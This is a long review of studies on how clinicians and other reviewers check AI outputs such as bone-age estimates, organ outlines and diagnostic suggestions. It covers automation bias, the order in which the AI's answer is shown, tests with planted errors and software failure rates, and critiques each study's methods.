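A trial can test accuracy more directly if its reference values come from people who did not see the tool's output, as in a large American bone-age trial. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, reports that David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues recruited 93 radiologists at six centres. The radiologists assessed 792 hand X-rays with AI and 739 without, and a panel of four experts provided the reference values. According to Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the radiologists knew that the suggested age came from AI and made the final decision themselves.

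| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from panel | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Gap over 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Gap over 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Reading time (median) | 142 s | 102 s |

Both accuracy and speed improved, but the average gain in accuracy was about 18 days of bone age. In an editorial published with the trial, the radiologist David Rubin called that gain too small to be clinically relevant. He also thought that saving 40 seconds per examination might not justify the purchase for a practice that does only a few a day.

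The effect on large errors is more impressive than the average effect. The share of children with errors of more than a year fell by 3.7 percentage points, or about one child in 27. The number with errors of more than two years fell from about 13 to about four, though these numbers are too small for a precise estimate.

Accuracy improved at five of the six centres and fell at the sixth, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*. The radiologists at that centre were more accurate than those elsewhere, and they more often changed an accurate AI value to a worse one.

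That habit explains why the radiologists did not get the full benefit of the AI, but not why they did worse with it than without it, since ignoring it completely would have left their performance unchanged. They may have followed some of its bad suggestions while rejecting good ones. The result could also be due to chance, because the centres contributed only about 255 readings each on average.

Rubin also objected to using radiologists as the reference. If the software is already better than they are, its correct values will count as errors wherever the panel is wrong. A comparison with a human panel can still show whether AI brings other radiologists closer to expert opinion, but it cannot show that the software is better than the experts.

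### When the tool alone does better

Chang, Chou and colleagues compared AI-assisted radiologists with the software alone in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists’ bone age assessment accuracy*, a crossover study from Taiwan published in 2025. Six radiologists assessed 200 hand X-rays both with and without AI over four months. With AI, they could mark whether they agreed with its value. Two experts provided the reference values.

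| Radiologist | Error alone (years) | Error with AI (years) | Disagreements with AI, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 65 |
| Senior 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 65 |
| Mid-level 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 23 |
| Mid-level 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 55 |
| Junior 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Junior 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 27 |

The radiologists' average error fell from 0.74 years to 0.46 years with AI, but the AI's own error was 0.26 years. Every radiologist was more accurate with the AI than without it, but would have been more accurate still by copying its values.

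Chang and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less experienced radiologists more, because the junior radiologists disagreed with the AI less often. Their results do not support this. Junior 1 disagreed least and became the most accurate of the six readers. With AI, 28 of the 1,200 assessments were worse by at least a year, and each junior made one of these. Twelve came from Mid-level 1, who had been the most accurate reader without AI. Testing for automation bias would require looking at the images on which the tool was wrong.

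Junior 2 must have marked agreement with some of the AI's values and then recorded different ones. This radiologist disagreed with the AI on only 27 of the 200 images. If Junior 2 had copied the AI's values on the other 173, the errors on the 27 would have had to average at least 2.5 years to produce the overall error of 0.60 years. The published standard deviation is too small for that. Counts of accepted and rejected results can therefore be misleading unless the researcher also compares the recorded values with the AI's.

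The AI's low error may partly reflect agreement with the two experts who set the reference, because they had also determined the bone ages of 1,971 of its training images. A radiologist who followed the AI would also have moved towards those experts' habits. This may partly explain why the average gain was 3.4 months in Taiwan and only 0.6 in the American trial. The Taiwanese radiologists also had more room to improve, with an unaided error of 8.9 months.

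### Outlines that agree without being more accurate

Tools often make professionals more consistent, which is useful when several people follow the same patient. *Effect of AI-assisted software on inter- and intra-observer variability* (2022) concludes that bone-age software can eliminate variation between readers and between repeated readings by the same person. It reports improved accuracy only for less experienced radiologists.

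Agreement between a tool and professionals has a similar limitation. *Beyond chronological age* (2026) describes a commercial bone-age tool as reliable because its estimates correlate with those of paediatric radiologists. The correlation would be just as high if the tool added a year to every estimate.

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) distinguished agreement from accuracy. Two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans, first by hand and then, two months later, by editing outlines from commercial software without seeing their earlier work. They did each task twice on the same 15 patients, having been told there were 30.

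Editing made the oncologists more consistent. The overlap between their prostate outlines, measured by the Dice coefficient, rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 when they edited. Each oncologist's two attempts also became more alike. The researchers then compared the outlines of 25 patients with a reference that three specialists had drawn together.

| Overlap with reference | AI, unedited | Oncologist 1, by hand | Oncologist 1, edited | Oncologist 2, by hand | Oncologist 2, edited |
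|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Both oncologists outlined the prostate more accurately by hand than by editing the AI's outline. Their edits closed only about two thirds of the gap between the AI's overlap with the reference and that of their hand-drawn outlines. If both had accepted the AI's outline unchanged, their agreement with each other would have been a perfect 1, but their overlap with the reference would have been only 0.74.

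The second oncologist's edits look worse on another measure, the distance between two outlines where they differ most, leaving out the most extreme 5%. This distance from the reference was 5.4 millimetres for the hand-drawn outline, 9.7 for the unedited AI outline and 11.8 for the edited one. For the bladder, whose edge is easier to see, the same oncologist's edited outlines were better than the hand-drawn ones on both measures.

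Arjmandi and colleagues consider automation bias a possible cause, but suggest the oncologists may also have deliberately stopped once an outline was good enough. Both explanations would lead to similar outlines, so they cannot be told apart from the study's results. Interviews after each case or a record of which areas the oncologists inspected might help. The paper does not identify the two prostate oncologists on the panel. If they were the same two who drew outlines in the study, the reference would probably favour their hand-drawn work.

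The researchers also calculated radiation doses for nine patients per oncologist. They made a new treatment plan for each outline, and all the plans met the hospital's criteria. This doesn't show that the outlines were accurate, because a plan can cover an outline well even if the outline misses part of the prostate.

The researchers also took radiotherapy plans made for the reference outline and calculated how well they covered the other outlines. The plans covered the edited outlines better than the hand-drawn ones, even though the edited outlines overlapped less with the reference. This was because the edited outlines were too small in the middle of the prostate, which made them easier to cover. A more useful test would make the plan from the edited outline and then calculate the dose to the reference prostate, which would show whether the plan missed tissue that needed treatment.

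### How long editing takes

Arjmandi and colleagues did not record times, but Doolan, Charalambous and colleagues did in an earlier comparison of products, *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring* (2023). They tested five systems as they stood in April 2022. Oncologists at a centre in Cyprus outlined organs by hand and, at least six weeks later, corrected the software's outlines for the same patients.

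| Body area | Organs | Drawing by hand | Correcting, fastest system | Correcting, slowest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | 22 min | 1.4 min | 7.8 min |
| Head and neck | 19 | 97 min | 4.4 min | 22.7 min |
| Lung | 6 | 26 min | 0.4 min | 6.0 min |
| Prostate | 10 | 42 min | 0.1 min | 7.4 min |

Correcting automatic outlines of organs was 64% to 99% faster than drawing them by hand, except for the bowels, where corrections took up to 206 seconds, about as long as drawing. Doolan and colleagues suggest that users question a model's value when correcting its outlines saves so little time. A department could turn off automatic outlines for such organs and keep them for the rest.

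The fastest times are hard to believe for a full review. A correction time of 0.1 minutes for the prostate region means about six seconds for ten organs, each appearing on many slices of the scan. The figure probably covers the editing but little of the inspection. By comparison, the oncologists in the Swedish uncertainty-map study needed roughly five to seven minutes to correct two organs.

Other choices affect the comparison. The researchers timed corrections for only three patients per body area and system. If a system did not outline an organ, they gave that system the average correction time of the systems that did. They counted the software's running time as zero, although one of the five products required the user to start it by hand.

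Correction brought the outlines closer to the original hand-drawn versions. For the breast patients, overlap with the originals rose by 0.01 to 0.06. But the same oncologist drew the originals and made the corrections, so this shows that people partly restore their own earlier outlines, which may contain errors.

### What edit logs reveal

Software can also record each change a reviewer makes. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, used such logs to study how people label video. Eighteen volunteers marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style clips and whether each event was normal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch and five with AI suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds.

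| What happened to the AI's suggested events | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 24% |
| Start or end moved | 65% |
| Relabelled | 50% |
| Split or merged | 57% |
| Deleted | 0% |

The categories overlap because a person could both move an event and relabel it. The volunteers changed three quarters of the suggestions in some way, so they were not just clicking "accept". Yet they never deleted a suggestion, and they moved the boundaries by little more than a second on average. They may have worked within the AI's division of the clip without asking whether each event belonged there.

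The final labels support part of this explanation. With AI, people agreed more about when the events they had in common began and ended, and the spread of end times fell by 42%. But the number of events they marked varied more, and the variety of labels hardly changed. The suggestions therefore seem to have increased agreement about timing more than agreement about what happened. The clips had no single correct answer, so the results can't show whether the shared timings were better.

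Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that active editing does not rule out anchoring. Their data would allow a stronger test, because other volunteers labelled the same clips without AI. If most volunteers with AI kept a suggested event that no volunteer without AI labelled, they probably labelled it because of the suggestion.

Medical edit logs need a similar comparison. The cardiologists in the ejection-fraction trial changed 63% of the AI's values, but their final values still seem to have been drawn towards the AI's. A low edit rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking. Logs are better for finding what to investigate, such as an organ that every oncologist redraws or a reviewer who never changes anything.

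### Designs that measure accuracy

Suppose a tool overestimates every ejection fraction by five points and all the cardiologists accept its values. They will agree perfectly, make no edits and finish quickly, but every record will be wrong. Only a comparison with a reference value can reveal the error. The people who set that reference should not see the tool's output, and preferably should not have labelled its training data.

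Researchers can randomly assign cases to review with or without the tool, as in the American bone-age trial. When few professionals are available, a balanced crossover is more efficient because each person assesses the same cases with and without the tool, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The analysis should also include the tool's unedited output, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the corrections helped.

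Cardiac MRI could provide a reference for ejection fraction that does not depend on ultrasound tracings. If absolute errors had a standard deviation of 6 points, about the same as the gaps in He and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 570 scans per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in average error. That is a third of the number in the trial, but an MRI for each patient would cost far more than a second look at an existing scan.

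Researchers could also measure how much the starting value influences the final one by assigning the starting value at random. For the same scan, one group of cardiologists might start from a sonographer's 55% and the other from the software's 61%. If their final values averaged 56% and 59%, half of the original six-point gap would have remained after review. Comparing the final values with MRI would then show which group was closer to the truth.

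## Trials that changed when the output appears and what the reviewer must do

Reviewers who see a tool's value first tend to settle on a final value close to it, as the cardiologists in the ejection-fraction trial seem to have done. A department can try to reduce this effect by changing the correction workflow without changing the software. Most such changes are versions of five designs.

| Design | What happens | Error it targets | Cost in time |
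|---|---|---|---|
| Output first | The tool's value is on the screen from the start | The reviewer's own unaided mistakes | Lowest, since nobody measures by hand |
| Own answer first | The reviewer records a value, then sees the tool's and may revise | Anchoring and acceptance of wrong output | A manual measurement of every scan |
| Output on request | The tool's value stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it | Following the tool by default | A manual measurement whenever the reviewer doesn't ask |
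| Output only on disagreement | The reviewer records a value, and the software interrupts if its own is too different | The reviewer's slips, without anchoring the first answer | A manual measurement of every scan, plus a second look at disagreements |
| Required step | The reviewer must do something before accepting, such as wait or inspect each outline | Acceptance without checking | The length of the step |

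In the two designs that always require the reviewer's own answer, the reviewer must again spend about two minutes measuring by hand, which cancels nearly all the time that automation saved in the ejection-fraction trial.

When the output is a measurement, someone also has to decide how large a disagreement justifies interrupting the reader. If the reader's and the tool's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points, a five-point limit would interrupt the reader on about half of all scans, and a ten-point limit on about one in six.

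### Forcing people to think

Later trials often refer to an experiment on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the choices of 199 online workers who were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

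Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often workers found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

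Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. This small loss on three quarters of the meals cancelled most of the large gain on the rest. At the same rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points with a tool that was wrong in only one case in 20. It could still be worthwhile if the tool's errors were especially harmful.

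When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation between ratings and performance, and the average difference in liking was small. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system often, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the immediate displays 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Dislike of the forcing designs was clearer among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also benefited most from them.

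Some resistance is likely in any job. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using cognitive forcing only on cases where it is likely to help, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. A confidence score could then trigger a more careful review without the reviewer having to interpret it.

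The experiment can't show which of the three designs is best, because their results did not differ significantly. Leaving out part of an explanation may also make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In one of them, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

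### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's output. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the output with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first. The output gave a confidence score for each finding and a red flag if the score was 60% or more.

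| | Output first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 s | 191 s |

The AI alone was right on 94% of findings. Radiologists who answered before seeing its output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side is right in every disagreement. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained.

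Answering first therefore protected these radiologists from wrong output mainly because they disregarded nearly all output that contradicted them. On the findings with the most reliable reference values, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for radiologists who saw the output first. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often than the other group (94% against 96%). They also rated the AI as less useful.

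The equal times are encouraging but may not apply to measurement. The form started with every finding marked absent, and only about 7% of findings were present, so recording a first answer took few clicks. Tracing a heart chamber takes much longer. Individual radiologists' times also ranged from about one minute per X-ray to more than six, so a moderate difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed.

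The red flag had a surprisingly large effect. Radiologists who saw the output first reported 20% of findings with an AI confidence of 55–59%, just below the flag, and 48% of those at 60–65%, just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump. Software that labels an ejection fraction "Normal" also applies a cutoff to a continuous scale, so the label may influence the reader more than the number does.

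Seeing the output early can also change what else a reader considers. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, radiologists using AI paid less attention to the patient's clinical history. The history can reasonably lose some value if the AI already supplies part of the same information, but the loss was about 2.6 times what a rational reweighting of the evidence would produce.

### Pharmacists interrupted when they disagreed

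*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the software's output first with showing it only when the software disagreed with the pharmacist. The software was the same kind used in Lester and colleagues' trial of confidence histograms. Fifty US pharmacists each checked three sets of 100 photographed bottles, in an order that varied between pharmacists.

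For one set, pharmacists saw the software's ticks and crosses from the start. For another, they first accepted or rejected the bottle, and had to confirm their decision in a pop-up only if the software's prediction conflicted with it. For the third set, they had no help. As in Lester and colleagues' trial, the choice of photographs lowered the software's accuracy from its normal 98.5% to 79%. After each assisted bottle, pharmacists learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

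Timing alone made little difference to how much trust changed from one bottle to the next: 6.1 points on average with the constant display and 5.6 with the pop-up design. Within the pop-up design, trust changed by 15.8 points after an interruption and by 2.8 when the software agreed and showed no pop-up. False alarms about correctly filled bottles lowered trust by 18.1 points when they arrived as a pop-up and by 16.0 when the crosses had been visible all along.

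Losing trust after a false alarm is reasonable, so these results don't show that pop-ups are a worse design. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, the trial was also meant to test whether timing affects accuracy and speed. The paper reports neither outcome, so a pharmacy can't use it to determine which design catches more wrong pills or takes less time.

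The paper's counts show a problem with the test, because 837 of the 1,031 pop-ups (81%) were wrong. A pop-up appears only when the pharmacist or the software has made a mistake, and the pharmacists' first answers were wrong on only about 5% of bottles, so the weakened software caused most disagreements. If the software had its normal accuracy, the pharmacists kept the same error rate and the errors were independent, about 78% of pop-ups would be right, and pharmacists might come to value the interruptions.

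### An AI opinion before or after the clinician's

Two recent trials studied diagnosis with language models. In the first, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own reasoning with the physician's and comment on both.

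The trial assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's opinion first. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. They could revise their answers after reading its response. Their first answers were the baseline.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI opinion second | 82% |
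| AI opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored above the baseline whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Those who answered first also had a second chance at each case, which may explain part of their gain. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect care.

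Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI came first and 688 seconds when it came second. The 688-second average rises to 723 seconds if the six physicians who did not follow the procedure are excluded.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. Everett and colleagues compared its supposedly independent diagnoses with physicians' first answers to the same cases, using 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52% and 24%, respectively.

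The sample was small, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after noticing signs of it in the transcripts, but a gap of 14 cases to one is hard to attribute to chance. Having the physician answer first may protect the physician's judgement, but if the AI sees that answer, its agreement is no longer independent support. A safer system would record the AI's opinion before showing it the physician's.

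In another experiment with physicians, reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues asked participants to think aloud as they diagnosed patients. According to Kim and colleagues, physicians who received advice after making their own diagnosis engaged with it more deeply and were more accurate than those who received it with the case. The best order may therefore depend on the task and on how willing people are to reconsider.

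### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The second language-model trial kept the order the same and added a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians who had trained in using AI six written cases, with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could consult if they chose. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

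The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a behavioural nudge, meaning a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. One part of the nudge reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The other part gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

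The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in. The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial.

The traffic-light rating in the physicians' nudge gave them new evidence about each case, much as a confidence score does, but it came from models other than the one that gave the advice. This may be why the nudge improved accuracy while the confidence displays for pharmacists and translators had no clear benefit. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rating.

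The planted errors may also have made the warning look better than it would be in practice. A model can probably recognise an error that someone has inserted into another model's answer. Errors that ChatGPT makes by itself may be harder to detect, because other models were trained on similar text and may make the same ones. The light would then reassure physicians about wrong answers. The overall difference in scores doesn't show whether physicians also rejected more good advice.

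### What applies to a measured number

Both language-model trials used written cases with many possible answers. In such cases, an AI can suggest a disease that the physician had not considered, and an early suggestion leaves more time to pursue it. An ejection fraction offers no such new idea, so the fact that physicians made better decisions when they saw the AI's opinion first is a weak reason to show a measurement first. Physicians' influence on the AI is also irrelevant to software that reads only the image, although it could matter for a program that starts from points the user has placed.

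The traffic light is easier to adapt. A department could run a second, independently developed program on each scan and warn the reader when the two values are far apart. This should catch gross errors, such as an outline around the wrong structure, but would miss a five-point bias that both programs shared.

An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) is closer to measurement because people had to estimate numbers. They saw a high or low number either before or after reading background information. The average estimate was about 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. Showing the number later meant it influenced estimates less, but still considerably. Resisting the number always helped because it was misleading by design, whereas resisting the AI's estimates in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did not always help.

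Of these changes, the nudge has the strongest evidence of better accuracy, because both groups had the same recommendations and only one had the warning. Evidence on the order of answers is mixed. Yin and colleagues' result supports having the reviewer answer first, Everett and colleagues' supports showing the AI's answer first on some decisions, and the veterinary radiologists were about equally accurate either way. Forcing designs reduced errors when the AI was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy, and their main test used lay people. The pharmacist paper shows only that pop-ups on disagreement changed trust.

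For ejection fraction, a reasonable compromise to test would be requiring readers to make their own measurement before seeing the software's only on the 20% of scans with the lowest confidence scores. If each measurement takes two minutes, this would add an average of 24 seconds per scan. A trial should check the final values against an independent reference and count how often readers changed their first measurement when the software's was better.

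## Tests with planted errors

A department that has chosen a correction workflow still needs to know how many errors get through it. In hazard testing, researchers put known errors into otherwise normal work and count how many the usual checks catch. This is quicker than waiting for errors to occur. If a tool makes a serious error on one scan in 200, an observer would have to follow 10,000 reviews to see about 50 errors, and would need a reference value for every scan to recognise them.

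The clearest examples come from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which is developing the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines organs and designs radiotherapy plans for clinics with few resources. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues chose the errors for *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) from an earlier analysis of how the process could fail. Each error had to have happened before, be serious enough to affect the radiation dose, and be possible to simulate. The researchers told participants that the study was evaluating the software's usability and did not mention errors.

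### An approval step that caught nothing

The 2023 test covered three points at which a person must approve something before the software continues.

| What the person approves | Reviewers | Planted errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment request | 4 trainee oncologists | Wrong dose, wrong lymph nodes | 6 of 8 caught |
| Treatment request, redesigned form | 5 other trainees | The same two | 10 of 10 caught |
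| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | Three faults in scans or reference points | 4 therapists caught all three |
| Final outlines | 3 physicists | Ten slices missing from a target outline | 0 of 3 caught |

Two of the first four trainees failed to notice the wrong lymph nodes, and all four complained that the form packed too much into a list. The redesigned form separated the two sides of the neck, and no trainee who used it missed the error. The new form may well be better, but the numbers are small. If the redesign had made no difference, both misses would still have fallen in the first group about 18% of the time.

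The fifth therapist pointed out all the faults aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway. A test that recorded only what reviewers noticed would have missed this failure.

In the test of outlines, the first physicist caught one of two errors before the researchers found a bug that hid edits from the reviewer. They fixed the bug and started again with five plans, one of which had slices missing from an outline. None of the remaining three physicists noticed the missing slices. Three reviews are too few to establish a detection rate, because even if each physicist had a 50% chance of catching such an error, all three would miss it about one time in eight.

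Participants explained why they had missed the errors. They had to upload a file, match the name of every organ and then approve the outlines, so the step felt like a way of moving the plan along. Several said that outlining was not their job and that they were uncomfortable questioning the software or a physician's judgement. They had to read the outlines in a long PDF instead of their usual planning software. Nealon and colleagues concluded that this approval should not count as a quality check, and that a physician must review the outlines before the final plan.

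### Wrong entries carried into a finished plan

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, later tested whether review at the end of the process catches errors planted at the start. Five physicists reviewed 20 automatically made plans for prostate cancer, five of which contained wrong entries. Two of those five had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60, and four had the wrong safety margin, the extra tissue that a plan treats around its target because patients and organs move. One plan had both errors.

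These were human entry errors carried through an automated system, not measurement errors by the AI. The software built each plan around the numbers it received, so a confidence score for its outlines would not have revealed them. The usual dose figures also looked normal. With the wrong margin, 98% of the prostate target typically received at least 59.0 gray, above the required 57. Measured against the target with the correct margin, the figure was 56.2 gray, below the requirement.

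The physicists never flagged a correct prescription. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong ones, but the rate seems to be about 70% based on the published counts (four of five physicists in the first ten plans, three of five in the rest).

The margins were much harder. Specificity in the table is the share of correct margins that a physicist left unflagged.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged, out of 16 | Specificity |
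|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 13% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| D and E | 0 | Did not check margins | – |

Catching all four errors is weak evidence of skill if the physicist flagged most of the plans. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20, and someone who picked 18 plans at random would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time. Physicist C flagged only ten, for which the chance is 4%, so C probably could tell wrong margins from right ones to some extent.

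The correct margin was 4 millimetres behind the prostate and 6 millimetres in other directions, but the incorrect margin was 3 millimetres all round. Two physicists measured the margin by hand on the screen, which is difficult for a three-dimensional shape. A third recreated it in different software, but planning programs expand the same outline slightly differently, so a correct margin can look wrong.

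The researchers tried two aids. In the second ten plans, each target's name stated whether its margin was standard. Physicists B and C cleared more correct plans in that set, but the patients were different, and anyone relying on the names would have cleared every correct plan. The researchers then added a reference outline 5 millimetres outside the target to the first ten plans. This didn't improve specificity either, perhaps partly because the correct prostate margin was not 5 millimetres in any direction.

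All five physicists worked at one institution, and their experience, which ranged from three months to ten years, did not predict who checked the margins. The team proposes to fill in each hospital's standard margins automatically and to warn users when they change one. Neither measure has been tested yet, but both would take effect before the error is hidden in a finished plan.

Some evidence suggests that checklists help reviewers catch errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists caught 68% of planted errors in automatically made plans without a checklist and 88% with one. They always used the checklist second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Among 14 trainees randomly assigned to work without or with the checklist, the rates were 53% and 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same paper cites earlier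 work in which physicists' review alone caught 63% of errors and all of a clinic's checks together caught 97%. Adding a reviewer helps less when each person assumes that someone else has checked the margin.

### How often real tools fail

Tests with planted errors measure how many errors people catch, but not how many the software makes in normal use. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) compared commercial software's outlines of four organs in 500 head and neck patients with outlines drawn by hand. They counted a gross failure when the overlap between the two was more than three standard deviations below the average in an earlier set of 50 patients.

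This rule picked out 44 of the 2,000 outlines. Inspection showed that in 20 of them the hand-drawn outline was poor, not the software's. The other 24 were software failures, or 1.2% of all the outlines. The failure rate ranged from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the jawbone. Most failures had a visible cause, such as earlier surgery, metal in the teeth or a tilted head. In one, the software had outlined a surgical plate as part of the jaw.

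The rate leaves out lesser errors. An outline of the right parotid, a salivary gland, could pass with a Dice coefficient as low as 0.51. The rate is also per outline, and the software can draw 22 structures. If they all failed as often as these four, there would be about one gross failure for every four patients.

Unusual outlines are a poor guide to failures unless someone inspects them. In *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced 19 of one program's 25 outlying kidney outlines to the hospital's inconsistency about whether to include the renal pelvis, the kidney's urine-collecting cavity.

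An average failure rate can also hide much higher rates in some patients. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) deliberately included people with pacemakers, collapsed lungs and artificial hips. An outline failed if at least two of four reviewers found it unacceptable. Heart outlines failed in 0% of typical chest patients and 27% of atypical ones, and aorta outlines failed in 10% and 60%. There were only 15 atypical chest patients, but reviewers who know which patients are atypical can check those outlines most closely.

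Failure rates also go out of date. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Real‐world clinical impact* that the average failure rate fell by about 81% when a Beijing hospital updated its outlining system for rectal cancer.

### Checking for one failure in 200

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in one case in 200. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors and have a specificity of 95%, so they wrongly flag 5% of correct results. In 1,000 cases, they catch four of the five errors and wrongly flag about 50 of the 995 correct results. The table compares this with the outlining software's higher failure rate and the 21% error rate in the pharmacist experiment, assuming the same reviewer performance.

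| Share of results that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | False alarms | Cases checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 50 | 250 |
| 1.2% | 12 | 10 | 49 | 104 |
| 21% | 210 | 168 | 40 | 6 |

At a failure rate of one in 200, there are about 12 false alarms for every error caught. If each check takes two minutes, catching one error takes more than eight hours of checking, plus the time to resolve the false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the error would mean irradiating the wrong tissue, but probably not if it would shift an ejection fraction by a few points. With physicist C's specificity of 63%, the number of false alarms would rise to about 370.

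The calculation assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, no matter how rare the errors are. Temple and Rowbottom doubt this and warn that a person who rarely sees a gross failure may miss one.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Early research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for infrequent events, used signals that appeared only briefly. A medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, but people still miss rare targets in such images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment on this effect, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

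*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of this in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal screening of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in screening, so those seven were visible to readers who expected to find cancer.

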